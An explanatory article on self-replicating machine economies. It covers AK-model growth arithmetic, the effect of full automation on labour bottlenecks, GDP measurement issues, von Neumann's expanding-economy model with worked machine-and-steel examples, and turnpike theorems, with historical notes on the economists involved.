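# Self-replicating machine economies and von Neumann closed-loop growth

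## The arithmetic of machines that make machines

A self-replicating machine economy is one in which machines, with little or no human labour, make everything needed to make more machines: steel, motors, chips, factory buildings, electricity, and replacements for whatever wears out. A set of production processes that supplies all its own inputs forms a closed loop. No such economy exists. Machine tools already cut parts for other machine tools, but people still do some of the work at almost every stage.

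A closed loop of machines that feeds its output back into itself grows by a steady percentage each year. The growth rate could be large because the loop doesn't have to wait for a new generation of workers to grow up. The rate depends on how much the existing machines can make in a year, how fast they wear out, and how much of their output people consume.

### Growth with a single good

Capital is a stock, a quantity at a moment, such as the lathes, trucks and buildings that exist on 1 January. Output is a flow, a quantity per unit of time, such as the steel that mills pour during the year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on how fast an automated economy could grow, Damon Binder (2026) puts the US stock of private equipment and structures at about $27 trillion, or $34 trillion with the roads, water systems and public utilities that industry relies on.

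Depreciation is the capital stock's yearly loss of value through wear and obsolescence. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year, and structures only 2 to 4 per cent. An electronics maker's capital is mostly short-lived equipment, so it has to replace its capital several times as fast as an electricity company that owns dams and transmission lines.

Now take an imaginary economy with one good, a machine that makes copies of itself. There are K machines, and each can make A machines a year, so yearly output is AK. The owners put a share s of that output back into the stock (the reinvestment share) and consume the rest. A fraction d of the stock wears out each year. Then

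change in K per year = sAK − dK

and dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = sA − d

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023) use the same equation, which economists call the AK model, for capital that reproduces itself. They interpret A as the number of machines a machine can build per year.

In a hypothetical economy, 1,000 machines each make half a machine a year (A = 0.5), for an output of 500. The owners reinvest 80 per cent of that output, or 400 machines, while 10 per cent of the old stock, or 100 machines, wears out. The net gain is 300 machines, so the stock grows at a rate of g = 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.3 per year.

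A stock growing continuously at rate g is e^(gt) times its starting size after t years, so it doubles when t = 0.693/g, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. At g = 0.3 per year, the stock doubles in 2.3 years. If each new machine sits idle until the next year begins, as in a year-by-year tally, 1,000 machines become 1,300, then 1,690, then 2,197, and doubling takes slightly longer, about 2.6 years.

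| Continuous growth rate g, per year | Increase over one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 35 years |
| 0.05 | 5% | 14 years |
| 0.10 | 11% | 6.9 years |
| 0.30 | 35% | 2.3 years |
| 0.69 | 100% | 1 year |
| 1.00 | 172% | 8 months |

The formula no longer contains K, so a thousand machines and a billion machines grow at the same percentage rate, provided that twice as many machines make twice as much. Growth is exponential at a constant rate even without invention, when A is fixed. If better designs also raise A over time, the rate rises and growth becomes faster than exponential.

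Depreciation makes growth more sensitive to the other two terms. Halving the reinvestment share in the example, from 80 to 40 per cent, cuts growth by two thirds, to 0.1, and lengthens the doubling time to almost seven years. At 20 per cent the economy only replaces what wears out, and below that it shrinks.

### The input that factories cannot make

Ordinary economies do not already grow this way, even though they have machines and could consume less and reinvest more, because A does not stay fixed when machines multiply while the number of workers stays the same.

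Suppose each of the 1,000 machines needs an operator, and there are only 1,000 operators. After a year of heavy reinvestment there are 1,300 machines, but 300 of them stand idle and output is still 500. If the owners kept reinvesting 400 a year, wear would rise with the number of machines while output stayed the same, until at 4,000 machines all 400 went to replacements. Sensible owners would stop long before that. They would replace only the 100 machines that wear out each year, which takes a fifth of output, and consume the rest.

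This is roughly what people do. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, observes that we consume about four fifths of what we produce and that most reinvestment replaces worn-out capital, because new factories would have no one to staff them. (The match with the invented numbers is a coincidence, though a convenient one.)

Real workplaces are more flexible than one operator per machine. A worker can often produce more with additional or better equipment, but each addition brings a smaller gain. Trammell and Korinek summarise the evidence by treating labour and capital as complements, meaning that when one becomes plentiful, a shortage of the other limits output. Capital accumulates with output and labour does not, so labour becomes the scarce input. Sustained growth then depends on technology that makes each worker more productive. In developed countries, that technology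 has advanced at about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution.

The economist Robin Hanson makes the same point more starkly in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He writes that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, while the world economy takes about fifteen years to double, because more capital is of little use without more workers. The post gives no derivation for the weeks-to-months figure, which is not a growth rate for a whole economy, where mines, power stations and buildings have to double too. But even if doubling physical capital took much longer than Hanson says, it would still be faster than the doubling of the world economy. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an earlier article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Hanson called human time and attention "the one permanent shortage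 in our entire economy" and noted that wages take about two thirds of all income in rich countries.

### When labour becomes a product

Full automation means that machines and AI do every production task that people do now. Factories then make the robots that replace workers, so the AK formula applies again, but it must include the cost of those robots.

If every machine in the example has a robot operator, labour no longer caps growth, but each working unit takes more resources to build. Suppose a robot takes a quarter as many resources to build as a machine and wears out at the same rate. A working unit then takes the resources of 1.25 machines and still yields half a machine's worth of output a year, so A falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Growth is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.22, and the doubling time is a little over three years.

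If the robot cost ten times as much, or two and a half machines, A would drop to about 0.14 and the economy would take almost half a century to double. An automated economy with very expensive robots could therefore grow more slowly than the present one. Binder expects robots and computer chips to take only a small fraction of an automated economy's output, which would put the real case near the first calculation. This is an estimate about hardware and prices that can't be derived from the formula.

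Similarly, in *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, "digital workers" take over tasks one after another, so labour gradually becomes something an economy can accumulate, and growth drifts towards the AK pattern. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call this new input "artificial labour". It does the work of labour, but investors can own it and buy more of it, as they can with capital.

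Edhan and Hellman also ask where the reinvestment share, s, comes from, which the one-good formula takes as given. Part of today's saving comes out of wages, so automation that cuts wages can reduce the funds for further automation. They define "breakaway" as the point at which saving from capital and artificial-labour income covers all investment without workers' savings. A closed loop could be technically complete without reaching breakaway, so s may be low just when A has become high.

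Trammell and Korinek show that for the stock of machines to grow fast, machines need to replace people only in making capital goods. People could still cut hair and care for children while the stock compounded, although their consumption might then grow no faster than human productivity in those services.

Land and natural resources are the more serious omission. In the formula, doubling the machines always doubles output, as if ore, energy and sites were unlimited. In Trammell and Korinek's version with a fixed supply of land, adding machines eventually stops raising output unless technology also improves. They doubt that this limit would bind soon, because natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth.

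### Physical output and GDP

In this subject, growth means growth in physical output, such as tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours, trucks and robots. In an economy with only one good, physical output grows at the same rate as real GDP, the usual measure of output after correcting for inflation, but with many goods the two growth rates can be completely different.

Statisticians measure real growth as an average of the growth rates of all goods and services, weighted by each one's share of spending. Suppose the output of manufactured goods doubles every year while the number of haircuts grows by 1 per cent. If people spend half their money on each, measured growth is about 50 per cent. But as manufactured goods become cheap, buyers may move most of their spending to what is still scarce. If manufactured goods fall to 2 per cent of spending, measured growth falls to about 3 per cent, even though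 factories still double their output every year.

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, considers a purer case, an economy that produces only food, with output growing at 5 per cent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows at 1 per cent. People are better off because they have as much food as before and music too, but as spending shifts towards quartets, real GDP growth falls from 5 per cent towards 1. Trammell concludes that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion of prosperity without an explosion of GDP, or the reverse. The exception is when everyone has the same tastes and divides a budget in the same proportions whether rich or poor, in which case real GDP tracks prosperity and the simple formula predicts it.

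Something like this may already be happening in the AI industry. The newsletter Import AI quotes an estimate that the sector's output was worth about $250 billion in 2025 and that its quality-adjusted output was growing by roughly 2,600 per cent a year. Revenue rose far less, because the price of a given level of AI capability fell almost as fast as the quantity increased.

Better index numbers only partly help. Statisticians once valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year, so measured growth depended on an arbitrary choice of year. In 1996, American statisticians switched to chain-weighting, which updates the prices continually. *What do GDP growth curves really mean*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has not transformed. Readers cited chain-weighting in response, and one added that a good should lose weight if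 people care little about having more of it. That seems right for consumers, but it is less useful for working out how many excavators or artillery shells a country can build. Chain-weighting also does not stop the shift in spending shares.

Binder leaves GDP aside for this reason, arguing that military power, employment and material abundance all depend on how much gets built. Physical output is also hard to total, since adding a tonne of steel to a truck requires some set of prices. When every good grows at the same rate, total output grows at that rate whatever prices are used. When the mix of industries is changing, measured growth depends on the prices chosen, so a single figure for total output needs care.

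### Von Neumann's two ideas

The mathematician John von Neumann studied such an economy, in which all goods expand in fixed proportion. By his own account, he first presented the work at a Princeton mathematics seminar in the winter of 1932. It appeared in German in 1937 and in English in 1945 as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*. In *The Genesis of John von Neumann's 1937 Growth Model Paper*, the historian Juan Carvajalino traces the work to several years of contact with economists in Berlin, Budapest and Princeton, and disputes the legend that von Neumann wrote it quickly in his spare time.

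In von Neumann's model, goods come "in the first place from each other", and the problem is to find how fast the whole collection can grow. He assumed that all income beyond the necessities of life goes back into production and that the supply of labour can expand without limit. The labour assumption was a simplification in 1932 that let him isolate the circular part of production, but full automation would make it close to literally true.

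Von Neumann's other idea, unrelated to economics, was a logical design for a machine that could build a copy of itself. He developed it in lectures from 1948 onwards, some of which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, notes that the design left out fuel, energy and repair. The design showed that self-copying was possible, but not how long a physical machine would take to do it.

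For decades the two ideas had little to do with each other, although the mathematician John Kemeny worked on both. He wrote a popular article on the automata in 1955, and in 1956 he published an extension of the growth model with Thompson and Morgenstern, *A Generalization of the von Neumann Model of an Expanding Economy*. Recent writing on AI and robots has brought the two ideas together, often under the name "industrial explosion". Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth* (2026), is about the growth rate of a "self-replicating economy", which Binder calculates by applying the 1932 model to government data on what industries buy from one another. In that calculation the industrial system as a whole copies itself, and no single machine in it needs to be able to.

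## Von Neumann's model of an expanding economy

The one-good formula leaves out the proportions between goods. An industrial system with spare steel but too few machine tools grows only as fast as its stock of machine tools. Von Neumann started from a list of every available production method and worked out how fast the whole collection of goods could grow, which methods would be used, and what the corresponding prices would be.

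### A machine-and-steel economy

The model consists of goods and processes. A process uses up fixed amounts of some goods and, one period later, yields fixed amounts of others. For example, an invented economy might have two goods, machines and steel, and three processes.

| Process | Uses | Yields one period later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Machine-building | 1 machine, 2 steel | 2 machines |
| 2. Steelmaking | 1 machine | 1 machine, 3 steel |
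| 3. Storage | 1 steel | 1 steel |

In machine-building, the machine that does the work comes out again at the end, together with a new one.

If machine-building and steelmaking each run once, together they use 2 machines and 2 units of steel and produce 3 machines and 3 units of steel. Both stocks have grown by half, so each process can run 1.5 times in the next period and 2.25 times in the one after. A process's intensity is the scale at which it runs, and the expansion factor, α, is the number by which all intensities multiply each period, which is 1.5 in this example.

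Other proportions give slower growth:

| Steelmaking runs per machine-building run | Machines multiply by | Steel multiplies by | The whole economy can multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 3 | 1.33 |

The economy can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing good. *Von Neumann's growth model* (De Martino, Marinari and Romualdi, 2012) calls such goods production bottlenecks. In the bottom row, machines are the bottleneck, and the extra steel piles up unused. Storing it makes things worse because stored steel does not multiply.

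Economists call the proportions in the middle row the von Neumann ray, or the maximum-growth composition. The corresponding von Neumann growth rate depends on how long a period lasts. If a period is a year, a factor of 1.5 means a continuous growth rate of 0.41 per year (the natural logarithm of 1.5) and a doubling time of 1.7 years. If a period is three months, the economy doubles in about five months.

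### The assumptions

As noted above, von Neumann assumed unlimited labour and the reinvestment of all income beyond the necessities of life. He also assumed unlimited natural resources and constant returns to scale, so doubling the inputs doubles the outputs. What workers consume counts as an input, so the inputs to steelmaking include bread as well as ore. Zalai (2003), in *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium*, adds the model's assumption that methods of production never improve.

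Because machines last longer than one period, von Neumann treated a one-year-old lathe as a different good from a new one. One process takes in a new lathe and yields its products plus a one-year-old lathe, another takes in the one-year-old lathe, and so on until the lathe is scrap. The model therefore needs no separate depreciation rate, since wear appears as the difference in price between a lathe and one a year older.

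The model treats slow construction similarly. A power station that takes three years to build becomes three one-year processes, and the unfinished station is the output of one process and an input to the next. The steel and concrete in it produce nothing until it is finished, so a long construction lag lowers the growth rate.

Leaving out the machines has large effects. Hamburger, Thompson and Weil (1966), in *Computation of Expansion Rates for the Generalized von Neumann Model*, applied the method to US industrial tables from 1919 to 1947 and got expansion factors of at least 1.5, which they called unreasonably high. The tables recorded what industries bought during a year but omitted labour and the equipment already in place.

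### Quantities and prices

In general notation, each run of process i uses an amount aᵢⱼ of good j (the input coefficient) and yields an amount bᵢⱼ of it (the output coefficient). The intensity of the process is xᵢ. Balanced growth requires, for every good j,

α Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ

The sum on the left is the amount of good j that all the processes use this period, and multiplying it by α gives the amount needed next period. That amount cannot exceed the sum on the right, which is what the processes produce. If there is more of a good than next period's production can use, its price is zero.

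Prices, written yⱼ, have to meet a matching condition. The interest factor, β, is one plus the interest rate per period, so interest of 50 per cent means β = 1.5. For every process i,

Σⱼ bᵢⱼyⱼ ≤ β Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ

The outputs of a process cannot be worth more than its inputs plus interest. If they were, investors would move into that process and drive up interest or its input prices until the extra profit was gone. If the outputs are worth less, the process makes a loss, so nobody runs it and its intensity is zero.

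Now let a unit of steel cost 1 and a machine 6. Machine-building uses goods worth 6 + 2 = 8 and yields two machines worth 12 in total, 1.5 times as much. Steelmaking uses a machine worth 6 and yields a machine and three units of steel worth 9 in total, also 1.5 times as much. Storage returns only the value put in, which is less than the 50 per cent interest rate requires, so it goes unused. The interest factor is 1.5, the same as the expansion factor.

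At any other price, one of the two processes in use would be too profitable. If a machine cost 4 units of steel, steelmaking would return 75 per cent and everyone would want machines. If it cost 10 units, building machines would return 67 per cent and everyone would want to build them.

### Why growth equals interest

α equals β whenever output has some value, not only in this example. Multiplying the quantity condition for each good by the good's price and adding up over all goods shows that α times the value of all inputs equals the value of all outputs, because surplus goods have a price of zero and drop out. Multiplying the price condition for each process by its intensity and adding up over all processes shows that β times the value of all inputs also equals the value of all outputs, because loss-making processes have zero intensity and drop out. Both α and β therefore equal the value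 of the outputs divided by the value of the inputs, which in the example is 21/14 = 1.5.

The equality of growth and interest rates assumes that owners reinvest all their interest in production. Zalai shows that luxury consumption lowers growth while leaving prices and interest unchanged. The interest rate is then an upper limit on growth. If the owners in the example consumed half the surplus of each good, the economy would grow by 25 per cent each period while investors still earned 50 per cent.

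We can also use prices to prove that no faster plan exists. Suppose a plan multiplied both machines and steel by 1.6. At prices of 6 and 1, its outputs would be worth at least 1.6 times its inputs. But no process or combination of processes can return more than 1.5 times the value of its inputs at those prices, so the plan is impossible. Von Neumann proved in general that α is the largest factor by which the whole economy can technically expand, and that β is the lowest interest factor at which some set of prices leaves no process with extra profit.

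The hard part was to prove that the two are always equal. Von Neumann considered the ratio of the value of all outputs to the value of all inputs, for any intensities and prices. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* describes a game in which a producer chooses intensities to maximize growth, while competition pushes prices towards minimum profit. The solution is a saddle point, like a mountain pass, which is the lowest point on the ridge and the highest point on the road across it. In the example, no prices can bring the ratio below 1.5 when the intensities are equal, and no intensities can raise it above 1.5 when a machine costs 6 steel.

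Von Neumann proved that a saddle point exists by extending Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology about continuous transformations that leave some point unmoved. Several sets of intensities or prices may solve the model for the same economy, but he found that α and β have only one value. If that value is below 1, the processes are unproductive and the economy shrinks however people arrange production.

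### Economies that split into parts

To get a single growth rate, von Neumann assumed that every process uses or produces every good, if only in a tiny amount. Storage breaks that rule because it involves no machines, and most real processes would break it too. In 1956, Kemeny, Thompson and a colleague generalized the model by replacing the rule with much weaker conditions. Every process must use at least one good, every good must be produced by at least one process, and total output must have a positive value. They also found a simpler proof that doesn't use a fixed-point theorem.

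In return they had to give up the guarantee of a single growth factor. If the example also includes rabbits, with a process that turns 1 rabbit into 3 and uses neither machines nor steel, there are two solutions. In one, the factor is 3 and only the number of rabbits grows, because nobody will build machines for a 50 per cent return when rabbits yield 200 per cent. In the other, the factor is 1.5, machines and steel grow as before, and rabbits are so plentiful that they are free.

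Hamburger and colleagues call the higher figure the "rabbit rate". The number of possible factors is finite, and cannot exceed the number of goods or the number of processes, whichever is smaller. Each belongs to a part of the economy that can supply all its own inputs. (Storage is self-contained too, but it adds no solution, because at any interest rate below 50 per cent machine-building or steelmaking would make an extra profit.)

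David Gale, a mathematician who wrote a 1960 textbook on linear economic models, removed the ambiguity by assuming that any workable pattern of growth must produce every good, which rules out a rabbit sector that outgrows everything else. Hamburger and colleagues preferred to set minimum outputs for the goods planners want and find the highest growth factor that meets them. The choice matters for an automated economy because a high growth rate is of little use if it occurs only in a small, self-sufficient group of industries that makes nothing anyone needs.

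### Finding the factor by bisection

With thousands of goods, nobody can find the best proportions by trial. Hamburger and colleagues gave a method that needs only a range in which the growth factor must lie. They guess a factor in the middle of the range, and count a good's surplus as its output minus that factor times the amount used. A computer then solves a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem, to find the intensities that make the smallest surplus among the goods as large as possible. The guess was too low if even the scarcest good has a surplus and too high if there is still a shortage, so each test eliminates half of the range.

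For machines and steel, the search starts with growth factors from 0 to 4. The first guess, 2, is too high because machines can double only if all of them build machines, which leaves none to make steel. The next guess, 1, is too low because equal intensities leave a surplus of both goods. The third, 1.5, leaves no surplus or shortage. In a larger economy, about 14 rounds give three correct digits if the starting range is about 1 wide. When an economy splits into parts, the smallest surplus is zero at every growth factor from the lowest to the highest, so the method finds only those two.

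The computer also selects the methods of production. Hamburger and colleagues cite a theorem by Gale that the fastest growth never needs more processes than there are goods, so two processes are enough for machines and steel. A long list of methods still helps, even though most of them would go unused. De Martino and colleagues studied large economies with random recipes, in which average inputs equalled average outputs, and found that growth was possible only when processes outnumbered goods.

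### "Not very good economics"

Many economists were unimpressed. In a recollection quoted by HET Website, Richard Goodwin said he read the paper in 1938 or 1939 for the economist Joseph Schumpeter and dismissed it as mathematical ingenuity. He later called this the greatest intellectual mistake of his career. According to Zalai, Tjalling Koopmans was still critical at a 1974 conference in Warsaw, where he praised the paper's methods but said its influence showed how much one could contribute in "a paper that is not very good economics".

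In *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, Kurz and Salvadori (2004) reply that Koopmans judged the model by the standards of a different theory, neoclassical economics. That theory, the mainstream since the late nineteenth century, starts from consumers' preferences and fixed supplies of labour, land and equipment, and treats prices as signs of scarcity. Von Neumann's model contains neither preferences nor fixed supplies. It resembles the older classical economics of Adam Smith and David Ricardo, who asked how an economy replaces what it uses up and what happens to the surplus.

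Von Neumann's odd assumptions seem less odd alongside those of the classical economists, who thought that population grew with the demand for labour, so employers could always find more workers at a customary wage. Robert Torrens had already suggested counting a worn machine as one of the products of the year's work. Kurz and Salvadori find no evidence that von Neumann had read these authors. They think he probably began from a 1929 paper by Robert Remak, a mathematician in Berlin, about an economy that produces just enough to replace what it consumes. The economist Nicholas Kaldor, a friend, remembered him complaining that the mainstream theory of the day paid too little attention to "mutually conditioned expansion".

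This is a good defence of von Neumann's choice of question, but it does not explain where the workers would come from. In modern economies the labour force does not expand whenever capital does, contrary to what Ricardo's generation believed. *Economic Expansion and the Interest Rate in Generalized von Neumann Models* (Morishima, 1960) brought the model closer to such economies by letting the real wage vary. A higher wage means more consumption and slower growth, and the paper set the wage at the level where the economy's growth matches its natural rate, roughly the rate at which the effective supply of labour grows. The labour supply then determines the growth rate again, as it does in the one-good economy with a fixed number of operators.

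### What robots change

Under full automation, robots are another good in the model, with their own production process. The machine-and-steel economy did not have to produce its operators. Suppose now that each run of machine-building or steelmaking also needs a robot, which survives the run, and that a robot factory turns 1 machine, 1 robot and 1 steel into 1 machine and 2 robots. All three goods can then grow by about 30 per cent per period, with roughly three runs of machine-building and three of robot-making for every four of steelmaking. This is slower than the earlier 50 per cent, but growth no longer depends on a supply of workers from outside.

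This works only if no human labour remains anywhere in the supply chain. A robot factory with no staff still depends on labour if people make its bearings. Zalai (1983), in *On the Productivity Criteria of Leontief Matrices*, defines complete automation as production by a self-sufficient group of industries that uses no labour, directly or indirectly.

Full automation also brings back the problem of multiple growth factors. In the 2003 paper, Zalai called them economically irrelevant and ruled them out by requiring that the goods workers live on have a positive value. That solution depends on production needing labour, so it fails in a fully automated economy. Anyone calculating a growth rate for such an economy has to specify which goods it must keep producing.

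Robots do not make von Neumann's assumption about natural resources more realistic. Kurz and Salvadori point out that he assumed land and other resources were abundant, which is different from leaving them out of production. They quote an 1814 letter in which Ricardo wrote that profits would never fall if each addition to capital could "tack a piece of fresh fertile land to our Island". Robots could clear land and dig deeper mines, but they cannot produce the land or the ore. Ore in the ground cannot enter the model as an ordinary good, because Thompson and colleagues require every good to be the output of some process.

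A gradual decline in ore quality would slow growth without stopping it. If steelmaking in the original example yielded 1 unit of steel per run instead of 3, the best factor would fall from 1.5 to 1.28, and steelmaking would have to run about two and a half times as often as machine-building. Unless new processes used less ore, a fixed annual supply of it would eventually stop growth, as a fixed supply of land does in the one-good economy.

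The model still assumes constant returns and full reinvestment, and reinvestment depends on what the owners want, not on who does the work. The growth factor applies only to an economy that already has the right proportions. If the example economy starts with 2 machines and no steel, it cannot build any machines in its first period and has to make steel before balanced growth can begin.

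## Turnpike theorems and the fastest path of accumulation

No real economy starts with the maximum-growth composition. Today's industries, for instance, exist in proportions that suit consumers. Suppose a planner inherits an economy with too much of some goods and too little of others, and wants as much as possible of one good by a set date. If the date is far enough away, the best plan is to move quickly to roughly the maximum-growth composition, stay near it for most of the time, and turn towards the target only near the end. This holds even if that composition resembles neither the starting stocks nor the target. Economists call such results turnpike theorems, after the American word for a toll motorway.

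### Four machines and no steel

In the machine-and-steel economy, a machine can either use up 2 units of steel to build another machine or make 3 units of steel, and unused steel carries over to the next period. Suppose the economy starts with 4 machines and no steel, and the planner wants as much steel as possible after 10 periods.

If all 4 machines make steel throughout, they produce 12 units per period, or 120 in total. The alternative is to expand first:

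| Periods | What happens | Machines at the end | Steel at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 4 machines make steel | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 3.33 machines build machines, 0.67 make steel, and 5.33 steel stays in storage | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| 3 to 9 | Half the machines build machines and half make steel, so both stocks multiply by 1.5 each period | 125.3 | 125.3 |
| 10 | All machines make steel | 125.3 | 501.2 |

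The second plan yields about 501 units, more than four times as much, and most of its steel appears in the last period.

This plan is still not the best, because it builds machines for one period too long. Building a new machine uses up 2 steel and occupies a machine that could have made 3 steel instead, so it means giving up 5 steel. The new machine then makes 3 steel per period, so it needs two periods to make up for that. Period 8 is the last period in which machines are worth building. If every machine switches to steel after period 8, when there are 83.5 units of each good, the total rises to about 585.

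The true maximum is about 588. To reach it, the economy stores slightly less steel in period 2. The ratio of steel to machines then swings around one to one, a little further each time, until a final burst of machine-building in period 8 uses up all the steel. These swings are large in a 10-period plan, but in a 30-period plan the ratio stays within 10 per cent of one to one from period 2 to period 19. Lengthening the plan further adds only balanced periods.

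Short plans never get near the balanced mix. The first new machine cannot appear before the end of period 2, and it needs two more periods to replace the resources used to build it. With a deadline of three periods or fewer, making only steel is best.

### What the theorem states

For any tolerance, such as 1 per cent, there is a number N such that the best plan, whatever its length, differs from the maximum-growth composition by more than that tolerance in at most N periods. In symbols, let xₜ be the list of process intensities in period t, scaled to add up to 1, and let x* be the same list on the von Neumann ray. Then for every ε > 0 there is an N such that, for every horizon T,

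|xₜ − x*| > ε in at most N of the T periods

N depends on the technology, the starting stocks, the target and the tolerance, but not on T. If N is 20, a 50-period plan could spend up to 40 per cent of its time off the turnpike, but a 1,000-period plan could spend at most 2 per cent. This is the weak version of the theorem, which allows the periods off the turnpike to fall anywhere. In the strong version, they come only at the beginning and end of the plan.

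Paul Samuelson conjectured the result in 1949, in an unpublished memorandum for the RAND Corporation. The name comes from *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958), a textbook by Robert Dorfman, Samuelson and Robert Solow, which compared maximum growth to a fast road "paralleled by a network of minor roads". A driver on a short trip may never use the fast road, but on a long trip it is worth a detour at each end. The book's proof covered only two industries and paths already close to the ray, and it had a gap. In 1963 Lionel McKenzie rigorously extended the result to any number of industries.

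By then Roy Radner had found a more general argument, published in 1961. *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal* (Radner 1973), a reprint of that article, proves that every optimal path stays close to the ray except in a number of periods that does not depend on the length of the plan. The starting point does not have to be near the ray.

### Radner's proof

Radner values every stock of goods at von Neumann prices, at which no plan can raise the value of its stocks by more than a factor of α per period. Suppose also that whenever the mix is noticeably off the ray, value grows by a factor of at most δα, where δ is a fixed number below 1. With δ = 0.95, each such period permanently reduces the maximum value the plan can reach by at least 5 per cent.

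The rest of the proof compares the best plan with a simple one:

1. If the economy starts with some of every good, it can discard whatever does not fit the ray's proportions and then grow along the ray until the deadline. This plan wastes some of the initial stock, but it still delivers cαᵀ units of the target good, where c is a fixed number.
2. The best plan must deliver at least as much. If a unit of the target good is worth v, the best plan's final stocks are worth at least vcαᵀ.
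3. If the best plan spends τ periods off the ray, its final stocks are worth at most δ^τ αᵀV₀, where V₀ is the value of the starting stocks.
4. Together these give vcαᵀ ≤ δ^τ αᵀV₀. The factor αᵀ cancels, leaving δ^τ ≥ vc/V₀, or

τ ≤ ln(V₀/vc) / ln(1/δ)

Suppose the simple plan delivers half of what growth at the full rate from V₀ would allow, so vc/V₀ is one half. If δ is 0.95, the best plan can be off the ray for at most 13 periods, whether it lasts 50 periods or 5,000.

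A plan that makes only steel loses potential value because stored steel earns nothing. At the von Neumann prices of 6 for a machine and 1 for steel, the 4 machines are worth 24 at the start. After one period the stocks are worth 36, the full 50 per cent gain. But the plan adds only 12 each period, so growth falls to 33 per cent in the second period and 9 per cent in the tenth, by which time most of the wealth is stored steel.

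In the first period, every machine made steel, which is far from the balanced mix, yet no value was lost. Steelmaking and machine-building are equally profitable at these prices, so only idle goods cause a loss. Radner's proof requires the ray to be the only direction of growth that earns the maximum profit. The machine-and-steel economy fails this condition, as does any economy in which separate industries can each run at zero loss. Radner names it as one of the proof's two most restrictive conditions. The other is that the planner's preferences among final stocks depend only on their proportions and scale, so that doubling two alternatives never reverses their order.

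The set of mixes that lose nothing is the von Neumann facet, and the theorem often still holds there because an unbalanced economy cannot stay on the facet for long. For example, if an economy starts with 10 machines and 12 steel and uses all its steel in every period to build machines, its steel per machine goes from 1.2 to 0.75, 1.4, 0.6, 1.7, 0.3 and 2.3. At 2.3 there is more steel than the machines can use, and some has to go into storage. An unbalanced economy may lose nothing in a particular period, but it loses something within every stretch of several periods, so the same counting argument works with stretches in place of periods.

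*Turnpike Theory* (McKenzie, 1976) extended the value-loss method to economies with such facets. Its proofs also allow technology and tastes to change over time, and they do not require a balanced path to exist. When there is no fixed ray to approach, the best paths from different starting points approach one another. This extension is useful for studying automated industry, where production methods would keep changing.

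### When the turnpike fails

In some economies, imbalance never slows growth. Suppose there are two kinds of machine, and each can make only the other kind. One A makes two Bs, and one B makes two As. The ray has equal numbers of both and doubles every period. An economy that starts with 10 As and 2 Bs has 4 As and 20 Bs after one period, and 40 As and 8 Bs after two. It doubles just as fast as a balanced economy but alternates between the same two proportions forever, unless the planner throws machines away. Morishima (1965), in *On the Two Theorems of Growth Economics*, showed that the turnpike property holds only on average when the technology permits cycles like this. Here the share of As alternates between 83 and 17 per cent, averaging 50.

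An economy may also have more than one ray. If a rabbit sector grows quickly but contributes nothing to steel production, the turnpike for a planner who wants steel is the slower ray. If several different mixes grow equally fast, the theorem can guarantee only that the best plan stays near the set of those mixes. Panek calls such a set a "multilane turnpike" and studies it in an economy whose technology improves with investment and converges to a limit. In that economy, a best path that reaches the multilane turnpike stays on it, except perhaps in the last period.

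The theorem also assumes that someone can direct the whole surplus. Michio Morishima conceded this at a Pontifical Academy of Sciences meeting in the 1960s. According to the proceedings, *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, his version required capitalists to reinvest all their income automatically, which fits no actual economy "unless all industries are nationalized". The techniques of the time were not enough to prove the theorem for a mixed economy, where private firms could work against the plan.

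### Consumption along the way

In all these theorems, the planner cares only about the stocks that exist at the deadline, and people consume no more in the meantime than production requires. A government building up its arms industry before a war might have this goal, but households do not.

In another family of turnpike theorems, the planner maximizes the total benefit from consumption over the whole period. Spear and Young (2013), in *Two-Sector Growth, Optimal Growth, and the Turnpike*, trace how the meaning of "turnpike" shifted from the first problem to this one during the 1960s, largely through the work of Hirofumi Uzawa, David Cass, Tjalling Koopmans and McKenzie. The newer turnpike is the best path when there is no deadline. HET Website's *Optimal Growth* illustrates it with a one-good economy that must have a specified amount of capital at the deadline. The later the deadline, the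 more closely the economy's best path resembles the turnpike.

The two kinds of turnpike can have very different growth rates. In the standard consumption models, production requires workers and the population grows at a given rate, so capital on the turnpike grows only as fast as the population. A turnpike theorem for these models therefore gives no reason to expect growth at the von Neumann rate.

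Discounting, which means giving future benefits less weight than present ones, weakens the consumption theorems. Radner's argument works because losses from staying off the turnpike add up until they exceed any fixed loss from moving onto it. If each period counts for only 70 per cent as much as the one before, a loss 20 periods ahead has less than a thousandth of its full weight. The total loss from staying off the turnpike is then limited, and may be smaller than the loss from moving onto it. Economists proved in the 1970s that the best paths still approach a balanced path when discounting is light enough. In the 1980s Michele Boldrin and Luigi Montrucchio showed that under heavy discounting almost any smooth pattern of movement, including a chaotic one, can be optimal for some economy.

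### Soviet and Japanese calculations

Kuboniwa (1983), in *ソ連経済のターンパイク径路と最適径路* ("Turnpike and optimal paths of the Soviet economy"), calculated ten-year plans for seven Soviet industries from 1966 data. The maximum balanced growth rate was 10 per cent a year, or 7.5 per cent with a broader definition of necessary consumption. Actual growth averaged 7.4 per cent from 1965 to 1970.

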